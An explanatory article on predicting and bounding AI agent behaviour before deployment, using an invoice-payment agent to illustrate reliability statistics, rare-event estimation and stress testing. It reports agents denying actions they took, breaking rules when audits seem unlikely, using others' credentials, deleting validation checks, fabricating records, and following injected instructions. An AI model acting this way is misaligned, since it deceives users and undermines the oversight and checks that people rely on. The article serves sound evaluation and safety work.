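# Predicting and constraining the behaviour of autonomous AI agents before deployment

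## What does it mean to predict what an AI agent will do?

An AI agent is a system in which a model, usually a large language model, carries out a task by choosing each action after seeing the result of the last. It acts mostly through software tools, which let it search a database, run code, send an email or move money. Agents meet situations that their developers did not foresee, so a developer cannot learn how one will behave just by reading its instructions. Before release, developers and their customers therefore try to forecast an agent's behaviour and set limits on what it will be able to do. Their methods come from statistics, the testing of safety-critical machinery and the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs.

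Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads each emailed invoice, checks it against the purchase order, writes to a manager when something needs approval, and calls a payment tool. The company's one rule is that no payment above £10,000 goes out without a recorded approval. The rule is simple, but the company still has to predict whether the agent will follow it over thousands of invoices.

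A run's trajectory is the full record of what the agent observed, reasoned and did, in order. Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state in which the run leaves the world. An agent can say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. It can also deny something it did. In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) ran four models as customer-service agents for a simulated bank, and the agent broke a rule in 287 of 3,120 runs. In about 26% of those 287 runs, it told the customer that it had not taken the action it had just taken. This figure is approximate because the customer's second message was scripted to presuppose a refusal, which may have invited the denial. Because an agent's account of its actions can be false, a forecast about the invoice agent should be about the payments it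 makes.

### The same model in a different harness

The harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools, memory and permissions. According to *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), the harness controls how tools appear to the model, what stays in its context, how errors are returned to it, and when the agent retries or stops. One harness for the invoice agent might include the £10,000 rule in the model's context at every step. Another might leave the rule in a policy manual that the model has to search. A third might send every payment to a second copy of the model for review.

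Huyut tested roughly these alternatives, holding the models fixed. A Qwen model handled 82.1% of cases correctly when it had to search for the policy and 93.6% with a reviewer, which moved it from last to first among the four models. A DeepSeek model's accuracy barely changed. The evidence that harness effects differ between models is only suggestive, because the statistical test fell just short of the usual threshold (p = 0.07). One of the bank's rules, which closely resembles the invoice rule, let the agent refund fees up to €50 per conversation and required it to escalate anything larger. Across the five harnesses, agents applied this rule correctly between 87% and 96% of the time.

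Differences between harnesses can be much larger when someone is trying to mislead the agent. In *HarnessRisk*, Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary office tasks with a malicious instruction hidden in a file or message. The model GLM-5.2 carried out the attacker's aim in 12.6% of runs in one harness and 54.7% in another. The harness also affects how well an agent does its task. In *SpatialBench* (2025), a set of biology data-analysis tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 38.4%, 48.1% or 61.7% depending on the harness.

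There is also good evidence that the harness matters less than the model. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran about 60,000 scored evaluations on six models and found that the harness explained only 0.5% of the variation in measured safety. Most of these were question-answering tests in which the models could not move money. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which did use agents, attributes 58% of the variation in outcomes to the model, 12% to the harness, 12% to the interaction of the two, and 18% to chance differences between runs. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a benchmark on which scores ranged over 4.9 points when one model was tested in five harnesses, and over 16.8 points when twelve models were tested in one harness.

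So a company choosing between models can reasonably treat the harness as secondary, but someone forecasting a particular deployment can't, because averages hide opposite changes. Under one of Gringras's harnesses, which splits a question into pieces and merges the answers, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points on a test of flattering the user, while Llama 4 gained 18.8 on the same items. In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), the results for one Qwen model differed between two harnesses in 134 of 570 cases, although the totals differed by only 16. Some of those differences must be due to chance, since each case had just three runs per harness. Still, a forecast has to be about the model and harness together. A test result for the model behind the invoice agent is evidence about the agent only to the extent that the test's harness resembles the agent's.

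### Ability and propensity

An agent may break the £10,000 rule because it is unable to follow it, for example if it misreads a decimal point or fails to convert a dollar invoice into pounds. Huyut's agents had similar trouble with dates, and no harness got them much above 70% on a rule that required counting fourteen days from the signing of a contract. An agent may also break a rule that it is able to follow. An agent's propensity to do something is how often it does it when free to choose.

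*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) shows that agents able to follow a rule may still break it most of the time. Twelve models acted as purchasing assistants under a regulation that required purchases over $1,000 to go to certified vendors, who charged nearly twice as much as the others. When the rule was stated as a plain command, ten of the twelve models complied in every scored trial, so those ten were able to follow it. The researchers then added that enforcement was by random audit, that detection was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34%. When they stated the rule as information instead of a command, kept the weak enforcement and had an employee mention a deadline, every model's compliance fell to 9% or below. Each condition had only about 25 trials, but drops this large can be detected in a small sample.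 The assistants only recommended vendors and did not make any payments.

A model's propensity therefore varies with the situation, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accordingly defines it relative to deployment conditions. This is also why an ability test reveals so little about propensity. A single success can show that an agent is able to ask for approval, but estimating how often it will ask on a Friday afternoon, with a supplier threatening to stop deliveries, requires repeated observations under those conditions.

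Ability and propensity differ in their mathematics as well. More ability never hurts, whereas a tendency can be too weak or too strong: an invoice agent with too little caution pays without approval, and one with too much holds up a £900 bill for stationery. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, model this with an ideal band. If θ is the strength of the tendency and the task tolerates values between $b_l$ and $b_u$, then

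$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta)),$$

where σ is an S-shaped curve rising from 0 to 1, *a* sets how sharp the edges are, and *A* scales the peak to 1. Remove the upper limit and the last factor becomes 1, which leaves the standard model of ability used in educational testing. In their experiments, ability and propensity together predicted behaviour better than either alone. The experiments used multiple-choice questions and models whose tendencies the researchers had deliberately pushed one way or the other, so the step from there to a working agent is a long one. Interest in taking it is official as well as academic: *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) lists the European Union's AI Code of Practice among the sources that recommend considering propensities.

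OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) makes the same distinction. It says laboratories should understand how a model is likely to behave in real use as well as what it can do.

### Four kinds of prediction

"The agent will follow the rule" could mean at least four things. From weakest to strongest:

1. Direction: the new version will make unapproved payments less often than the old one.
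2. Rate: about one in 1,000 payments above £10,000 will go out without approval.
3. Worst case: whatever arrives in the inbox, the chance of an unapproved payment will never exceed one in 100.
4. Guarantee: no payment above £10,000 will ever go out without a recorded approval.

A little notation makes the relations clear. Let *p(s)* be the chance that the agent breaks the rule in situation *s*. Let *D(s)* be the share of situations of that type in real use; the whole mix, with its frequencies, is the deployment distribution. The rate of failure is then

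$$R = \sum_s D(s)\,p(s).$$

A directional forecast gives only the sign of the change in *R* between versions. A worst-case forecast puts a ceiling on *p(s)* for every *s*, however rare, and can also cover severity, such as the largest sum the agent would pay out wrongly. A guarantee excludes every trajectory that breaks the rule. Each claim supports the weaker ones. A guarantee means that *p(s)* is zero for every *s*, a ceiling on *p(s)* for every *s* is also a ceiling on the rate under any mix of invoices, and two known rates show the direction of change.

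You can't infer an agent's worst-case error rate from its average error rate. Suppose the agent wrongly pays one in 1,000 ordinary large invoices, but one in five of those marked "overdue, pay today". If 1% of large invoices carry that mark, the agent wrongly pays about 0.3% of all large invoices. If the share carrying the mark rises to 10% at the end of the financial year, the average error rate rises to about 2.1%, seven times the earlier rate, even though the agent has not changed and its worst-case rate is still 20%.

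A test that exaggerates failures can still predict whether a new version will fail more or less often than the old one, provided it exaggerates about equally for both. For this reason, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) scores its forecasts separately on whether misbehaviour will rise or fall and on how often it will occur. A company that already trusts the old invoice agent may need to know only the direction of change, but a company installing its first such agent has nothing to compare it with and needs at least a rate.

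Testers have to search for worst cases deliberately. In an undated post on measuring alignment, OpenAI concedes that nobody can place a model in every possible environment, and describes giving "auditor" agents large amounts of computing power to hunt for failures, adjusting the task after each attempt. These auditors have caught models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that stood in their way, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. The fabricated records should worry the owner of the invoice agent, since an approval is a record. Such a search can prove that a bad case exists, but finding none doesn't establish how badly the agent could behave.

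A guarantee requires a precise statement of what must never happen, known as a safety property. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) write the task as checking whether π ⊨ φ, meaning that the plan π, a sequence of actions, satisfies the property φ. Here φ would be "an approval comes before any payment above £10,000", a claim about the order of events, which temporal logic can express. After reviewing 38 studies, they conclude that no existing system gives such guarantees for whole tasks. Even a sound guarantee would cover only what φ states. An agent that split a £15,000 invoice into two payments of £7,500 would satisfy φ without approval. Someone has to anticipate such gaps before a rule can close them. Huyut's bank manual closed the same gap for refunds by capping the total per conversation.

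### Why ordinary software is easier

A conventional payment program could enforce the invoice rule with one line of code that stops the payment if the amount exceeds £10,000 and the approval field is empty. A programmer can read that line and know what it does. An agent's behaviour is harder to predict, for several reasons.

AI agents' outputs are partly random, whereas flight-control software has to respond the same way every time to the same input. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran agents built on 15 models five times on the same tasks. They scored consistency as $(2\hat p - 1)^2$, where $\hat p$ is an agent's success rate on a task. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. They found low consistency across all the models,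 even with deliberate randomness turned off wherever the settings allowed it, because small numerical differences in how the hardware processes a request are enough to change what an agent does. An agent that handles a £14,200 invoice correctly today may therefore handle the same invoice differently tomorrow.

The agent's inputs are open-ended. The conventional program reads two fields, while the agent reads the whole email, including the supplier's complaint about late payment and the line claiming that the finance director has already agreed. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents coped well with technical faults, such as a tool timing out, but many did worse when the same request was worded differently. A software engineer would expect nearly the opposite. The finding means that a tester cannot list the inputs that matter by looking at the program's interface.

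Errors also compound. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, completes a 50-step task without an error about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). Real errors are rarely independent. If the agent misreads an invoice for £12,000 as £1,200 at the start, every later check can pass and the payment will still be wrong. Agents also repair some of their mistakes. According to *Finding the Right Fit*, whether they do often depends on whether the harness returns a failure to the model in a form the model can use.

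The most awkward difference is that an agent's actions change what it sees next. Write $h_t$ for everything that has happened up to step *t*, $a_t$ for the action the agent then takes, and $o_{t+1}$ for what comes back. The probability of a whole trajectory, from a given start, is

$$P(\text{trajectory}) = \prod_t P_{\text{agent}}(a_t \mid h_t)\; P_{\text{world}}(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t).$$

Each choice the agent makes affects every later $h_t$. If a new version emails suppliers to query discrepancies, it will receive replies that the old version never prompted and that are therefore missing from the old version's logs. The deployment distribution thus depends partly on the agent. The part of the product that describes the world is also uncertain. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that when an agent deals with other organisations' agents, a tester cannot see inside them,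 and evaluations based on past data become outdated as the setting changes.

### Three assumptions about situations not yet seen

Every forecast extrapolates from situations that someone has examined to situations that no one has. The available methods fall into three families, according to the assumptions this extrapolation relies on.

Simulation puts the agent into replayed or invented situations and counts how often it takes each action. For the invoice agent, this could mean processing last year's invoices with a dummy payment tool, or dealing with a made-up supplier who grows more and more insistent. This assumes that real situations will resemble the simulated ones in kind and frequency, and that the agent will act the same way in both. Where these assumptions hold, simulation can predict directions and rates.

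Formal specification means describing the possible actions and the rule mathematically, then proving that no permitted sequence of actions breaks the rule. The proof doesn't rely on resemblance between situations, because it covers every situation the description can express, including ones nobody has imagined. It does assume that the description leaves out nothing important. The mathematics treats "approved" as true or false, but the company records it as a row in a database, and the proof guarantees little if the agent has permission to write to that row.

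Testing within bounds starts by limiting what the agent handles. The company lets the agent pay only listed suppliers, only in pounds and only against existing purchase orders, and sends everything else to a person. It then tests the remaining cases as densely as it can. Even within these limits, it needs statistics to judge how much a run of tests without failures proves. The company assumes that unseen situations outside the limits never reach the agent. This approach depends on the limits holding and on the agent having the same memory, tools and training as when it was tested.

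## How much does a run of clean tests prove?

Suppose the company tests its invoice agent on 3,000 invoices above £10,000 that have no approval on file, and the agent asks for approval every time. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, because an agent that rarely fails will often pass 3,000 tests in a row.

Let *p* be the chance that the agent pays such an invoice without approval, and assume that the runs are independent. The chance of *n* clean runs in a row is then $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

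$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. After 3,000 clean runs, the bound is 0.1%. If the agent then handles 100,000 such invoices, a rate of 0.1% would mean about 100 payments without approval.

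*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that the 95% figure means that if the failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. It does not mean that the agent has a 95% chance of being safe, because that chance depends on how likely each failure rate was before the tests began.

The error bars usually printed beside test scores don't help when every run is clean, because the standard formula, $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, gives zero whenever the observed failure rate $\hat p$ is zero. It gives zero even after five runs, when the true rate could be as high as 45%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such error bars for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases. One of its examples is a tool-use test with 20 questions.

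A single failure raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so the company would need some 4,700 runs to support the same 0.1% bound. Only runs where the rule applies count towards *n*. If the company tests 3,000 ordinary invoices and only 60 exceed £10,000, then *n* is 60 for this rule and the bound is about 5%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about automatic checks, and recommends reporting them by type of requirement so that many easy checks don't hide an untested requirement.

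### Small rates over many payments and many steps

At a failure rate of $p$, the chance of at least one failure in $N$ uses is $1-(1-p)^N$. If the rate is 0.1%, that chance is about 10% over 100 payments, 50% over 700 and 95% over 3,000. For the company to have a 95% chance of getting through 100,000 payments with no failure, the rate would have to be about one in two million. Showing that the rate is this low at 95% confidence would take about 5.8 million clean runs, or 58 tests for every payment.

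The same formula applies within a task if *N* is the number of steps. To fail on no more than one 50-step task in 1,000, an agent would need to fail on no more than about one step in 50,000.

Measures of the longest task an agent can manage are therefore weak evidence of its reliability. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) describes the best known of these, the 50% horizon used by the evaluation organisation METR. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an agent completes half the time. If an agent with a ten-hour horizon were equally likely to fail in every minute of work, it would be 99.9% reliable only on tasks shorter than a minute. Real agents don't fail at a constant rate, so this is a rough guide.

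### Succeeding every time

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed a measure of whether an agent succeeds consistently. In their benchmark, an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop, using database tools and a written policy. The agent passes if the final database matches the one correct result and its replies contain the required information. The measure pass^k is the chance that *k* separate attempts at the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is

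$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

which is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain only successes. With six successes in eight attempts, pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%, and pass^8 is zero. The similarly named pass@k, common in tests of programming, requires only one success in *k* attempts. That suits a programmer who can throw away bad drafts, but a company can't throw away a bad payment.

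GPT-4o, the best of the 2024 models that Yao and colleagues tested, succeeded on about 61% of the shop tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%. Later scores are not directly comparable. Researchers have since corrected the airline and shop tasks, as *SEATauBench* (2026) notes, and a newer edition of the original benchmark adds banking and voice.

The fall from 61% to 25% is much smaller than independence would predict. If every attempt at every task had the same 61% chance of success, all eight would succeed only 2% of the time (0.61⁸). In *CORE-Bench* (2024), a test of reproducing published research, a GPT-4o agent succeeded on 22% of hard tasks and passed three times out of three on 8.9%, where independence would give 1.1%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the general result that pass^k is at least as large as the average success rate raised to the power *k* when the chance of success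 varies with some shared condition, such as the task. So the agent is nearly always right on some tasks and nearly always wrong on others, and the company needs to find out which invoices it tends to get wrong.

Passing the benchmark does not prove that the agent followed the policy. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could break the policy by returning an item without asking the customer to confirm, and still leave the database in the correct state. When they removed the policy from GPT-4o's instructions, its score on shop tasks fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, which suggests it mostly succeeded by using common sense. On the airline tasks, where the rules are less intuitive, its score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. An invoice agent could likewise pass thousands of tests because the invoices gave it no reason to pay early.

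### Tests that resemble one another

The rule of three assumes that each run is independent. Suppose the company built its 3,000 test invoices by writing 300 and having a model reword each one into ten versions. If the agent always treats all ten versions of an invoice alike, the company has effectively run 300 tests, and the bound is 1% instead of 0.1%.

When a test does produce failures, clustered standard errors correct for this. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for the purpose, credits the method for model evaluations to Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). Let $s_i$ be the score on case *i* and $\bar s$ the average score. The cases fall into clusters, here the 300 original invoices. Then

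$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{\text{clusters}}\Big(\sum_{i \in \text{cluster}}(s_i - \bar s)\Big)^2}.$$

The ordinary formula squares each deviation from the average separately. The clustered formula adds up the deviations within a cluster before squaring, so ten versions that fail together count as one large deviation. With ten identical versions per cluster, the clustered standard error is √10, or about 3.2, times the ordinary one. *evalci* reports that clustered errors can be more than three times the ordinary ones in practice.

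This correction fails for a clean record, because with no failures every deviation is zero and so is the clustered error. The cautious choice is to count each cluster as one test, which gives a bound of 1%. A less strict option is to measure the correlation ρ between results within a cluster on an earlier version of the agent that sometimes failed. The effective number of tests for *n* runs, with *m* test versions per cluster, is then *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ). If ρ is 0.5, the 3,000 runs count as about 545 independent tests and the bound is 0.55%, provided the new agent's failures are correlated to the same degree.

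Runs can also affect one another. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) calls independence a postulate, reasonable when the software and its surroundings in effect reset between uses. They do not reset if the agent keeps a memory or the test database still holds yesterday's payments. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, show that assuming independence can make a reliability claim too optimistic. They also find cases in which a perfect record gives less confidence than a record with a few failures, because strongly correlated tests would also produce an unbroken run of successes, and such tests contain little information.

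### Claims that testing cannot reach

Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants faced this problem decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers flight software that must have no more than a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing in a ten-hour mission. Software at that limit fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours. Seeing one failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

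Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking what an observer with no prior opinion should believe. After $t_0$ hours without failure, the chance of surviving another $t$ hours is $t_0/(t_0+t)$, so a system has an even chance of lasting as long again. If we count runs instead of hours, the invoice agent, after 3,000 clean runs, has an even chance of getting through the next 3,000 without failure and about a 3% chance of getting through the next 100,000.

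The best-known version of the argument concerns cars. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers, who caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. For a reliability per mile of *R* and a confidence of *C*,

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R} = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 1.09\times10^{-8})} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

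without a single death. This is the rule of three again. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, instead of just bounding it, would require about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. A few million miles would be enough for injuries, which are far more common. The worst failures tend to be the rarest, and so the hardest to bound by testing.

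Adding a second check may make an agent safer without making its safety any easier to prove. Suppose the invoice agent wrongly pays one time in 1,000, and a reviewing copy of the model misses one wrong payment in 1,000. Multiplying the two rates gives one in a million, but only if the two fail independently. Butler and Finelli examined the same reasoning for programs written by separate teams. They described an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence predicted. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others for any version. Two copies of one model should fail together even more often than programs from separate teams, since an email that fools the agent may well fool its reviewer. To confirm the figure of one in a million, the company would need three million clean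 runs of the combined system.

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a day could meet their target in 1.3 years of testing. Invoice agents are slow systems in this sense. Yao and colleagues paid about $0.61 per simulated conversation in 2024. At that price, 3,000 runs would cost about $1,800 and 5.8 million would cost about $3.5 million, which a bank might pay.

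More money for testing would not remove all doubt, though. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computing makes very large tests feasible, but doubt then shifts to the testing software and the method of judging results. Of 40 failures that Yao and colleagues examined, four came from mistakes in the test's own instructions. Missed failures matter more here than false alarms, because if the checker misses half of all wrong payments, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. Littlewood and Strigini also rejected the fixed limits, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses, that others had read into their earlier paper. How much reliability anyone can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence and the budget.

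### Starting from prior evidence

All these calculations assume that nobody knows anything about the system. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) argued in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that engineers usually know something, and that a design which justifies strong expectations of safety can reduce the testing required. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, requires only partial prior beliefs and fills in the rest as pessimistically as possible.

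Suppose the company is confident, with probability θ, that the agent's failure rate is at most one in 10,000, and wants to show that it is below one in 1,000. The pessimistic assumption puts the remaining probability just above one in 1,000, because an agent only slightly too unreliable is the hardest to catch. After *n* clean runs, the odds that the agent is good enough are

$$\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\left(\frac{1-0.0001}{1-0.001}\right)^n.$$

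With θ at 90%, the company reaches 95% confidence after about 830 runs instead of 3,000. With θ at 50%, it needs about 3,270, so the prior doesn't reduce the number of runs. With θ at 95%, it needs no tests, because the prior alone provides the required confidence.

But someone has to justify θ. A company might point to its earlier agents. Littlewood and Strigini use a formula in which *n* successes in *n* past projects support a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that the next will succeed, so eight successes would give 90%. But "success" here means a failure rate below one in 10,000, and each of those eight agents would need about 30,000 clean payments to demonstrate it. The new agent would also have to resemble them, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity between software products. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*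 (2025) concludes that choosing Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify less real-world driving. Prior evidence is worth using, but there may be very little of it for a new kind of agent.

### Two assumptions under every bound

The figures above hold only if the company drew its tests from the deployment distribution. If 1% of real invoices are of a kind missing from the tests, the 3,000 clean runs provide no evidence about that 1%. The agent might fail on all of them, so the upper bound on its failure rate is about 1.1%, eleven times the original. Attackers make this worse, because someone who finds an email that gets an invoice paid will send it again, even if no such email appeared before release. More runs from the same source don't help with either problem. Estimating the rate of failures too rare for sampling requires some form of extrapolation.

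The figures also apply only if the agent doesn't change. Butler and Finelli note that a failure rate that varies over time requires even more testing than a constant one, because testers have to measure it at each point of interest. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) holds that each new version of a self-driving car's software needs some road testing of its own. If the developer updates the model behind the invoice agent after the 3,000 runs, the count for the new version starts again from zero, unless the company has evidence that the update didn't change how the agent handles approvals.

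## Can failures too rare to appear in testing be forecast?

Suppose the invoice agent makes one unapproved payment in 100,000. According to *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), estimating a rate that low by plain sampling may take about a million samples. Researchers have tried to estimate such rates from fewer runs, either by testing mostly where failure is likely and correcting for that, or by measuring how close the agent came to failing and extrapolating.

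### Testing where failure is likely

Importance sampling lets a tester choose hard cases and still estimate the failure rate in real use. As before, *D(s)* is the share of real situations that are of type *s*. Let *Q(s)* be the share of tests that the company gives to that type. After *n* tests, the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{D(s_i)}{Q(s_i)}\,F_i,$$

where $F_i$ is 1 if the agent failed test *i* and 0 if it passed. The fraction is the test's weight, which is small for situations that the company tested more often than they occur.

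Suppose 1% of large invoices come with a demand for immediate payment, and the company uses half of its 3,000 tests on these urgent invoices. Each urgent test has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each ordinary one has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If the agent fails on 15 urgent invoices and no ordinary ones, the estimated failure rate is 15 × 0.02/3,000, or one in 10,000. At that failure rate, the company would have had about a 74% chance of seeing no failures if it had drawn all 3,000 invoices at random.

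But the company has now run only 1,500 tests on ordinary invoices, and by the rule of three, passing them all would only rule out a failure rate above 0.2%. Suppose one ordinary invoice in 5,000 carries a forged approval that always fools the agent. The true failure rate is then about three in 10,000. The company has a 74% chance of drawing no forged approvals, and its estimate then stays near one in 10,000. If it draws one, that single failure has a weight of 1.98, and the estimate jumps to nearly eight in 10,000. The method is right on average, but any single estimate is likely to be well off. If the company leaves forged approvals out of its tests, even the average is wrong. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage.

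### Learning from weaker agents

To choose *Q* well, the company needs a rough idea of where the agent fails, which is hard to get when failures are rare. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, got it from earlier, weaker versions of the same agent. Their agents were trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to drive a simulated car or keep a simulated humanoid standing. A typical fully trained humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes, but it had fallen far more often during its 300,000 episodes of training. The researchers used the training records to train a neural network to predict how likely the agent was to fail from a given starting position.

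To find a failure, they drew many starting positions and ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk. In the median case this took 33 episodes for the humanoid, about 3,100 times fewer than random testing. For the car it took five episodes, 198 times fewer.

They estimated the failure rate with importance sampling, testing each starting position in proportion to its natural frequency times the square root of its predicted risk. A position predicted to be 100 times riskier than another was therefore tested ten times as often, relative to its natural frequency. This gives the least noisy estimate if the predictions are right. Getting within a factor of three of the true rate, with 95% confidence, took 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000 for the humanoid (a 34-fold saving) and 750 instead of 11,000 for the car (14-fold). The savings were much larger for finding a failure,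 because a search can stop at the first failure while an estimate has to cover every kind.

Uesato and colleagues say their method depends on the weaker agents failing in ways related to the final agent's failures. This is plausible for falling over, but some failures take skill. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent for an electricity grid whose reward depends partly on the number of outages. A competent agent might loosen the sensor thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, which would reduce outages but risk a huge blackout. A less capable agent would struggle to get any code accepted. Similarly, an early version of the invoice agent might misread decimal points but never think of splitting an invoice to stay under £10,000. Testers who relied on its records would then look for decimal errors and could miss the invoice splitting.

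### Searching for the most probable path to failure

Adaptive stress testing, which comes from aviation, looks for the likeliest sequence of events that ends in failure. The tester builds a simulator and assigns a probability to each disturbance, such as a sensor error or a pedestrian stepping into the road. A search program then picks disturbances $x_1, \dots, x_T$ to maximise

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}) \quad\text{subject to the run ending in failure.}$$

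A few common mishaps in a row can score higher than one very unlikely event, so the search tends to find failures that engineers should worry about.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes using the method of that name on a prototype of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The search found several kinds of near mid-air collision, and the researchers also compared the prototype with the older system, TCAS. Their results contributed to the certification case for ACAS X. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), a search guided by deep reinforcement learning found likelier failures than an older search method and found them more efficiently. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) gives an example of a failure found by such a search, in which a predicted turn ran about three nautical miles past its intended end.

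The search finds one path to failure, and that path's probability is only a lower limit on the chance of failure because other paths may lead to it too. This limit also depends on the probabilities used in the simulator. Engineers can measure how often a sensor gives a wrong reading, but nobody has comparable figures for what a supplier will write next.

Adaptive searches are still useful for finding failures in language-model agents. In *CART* (2026), replaying fixed prompts to tool-using models exposed almost no failures, while a search that adapted its prompts found substantial failure rates in every model. Like the rates from OpenAI's auditor agents, these don't estimate how often the failures would occur in real use, because the search concentrates on weak points.

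### Extrapolating from near misses

A test that finds no failures is more informative if the tester can measure how close the agent came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures this with a query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model shows the unwanted behaviour when given that query. For example, a model might refuse a dangerous request 99 times and comply on the hundredth. Testers can estimate this chance by repeating the query or, for one specific answer, calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each word.

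The method converts each elicitation probability *p* into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*). Let *S*(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Jones and colleagues assume that, for the highest scores,

$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b.$$

This assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, those values follow one of three patterns, and the straight line belongs to the pattern known as Gumbel. The researchers fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test, then set *S* to 1/*n* to forecast the score that one query in *n* will exceed:

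$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}.$$

Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability *p* of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. From the first to the second, −ln *p* falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. The straight line implies that it will fall by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The forecast is therefore about 4.6% for the worst query in 10,000 and 13% for the worst in 100,000, even if the model never misbehaved in the test.

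Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for help in making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Since 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, some of the others must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. This is an advantage because a forecast that is too low makes a model look safer than it is.

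Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, so they did not count other wordings of the same instructions. In a smaller test that counted any response containing a key word, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

The experiment closest to an agent's decisions used 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set a model up for a particular job. The model answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. When no prompt in the test had made the bad answer more likely than not, the forecast of that answer's probability under the worst prompt was off by 0.14 on average, only slightly better than the bell-curve forecast, which was off by 0.18. The researchers caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in open-ended tasks.

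The forecasts in the experiments covered at most 1,000 times as many queries as the tests, because checking a forecast requires running all the queries it covers. For the invoice company, that would mean forecasting at most three million payments from 3,000 tests. The test and deployment queries also came from the same source in every experiment.

### Using the model's internals

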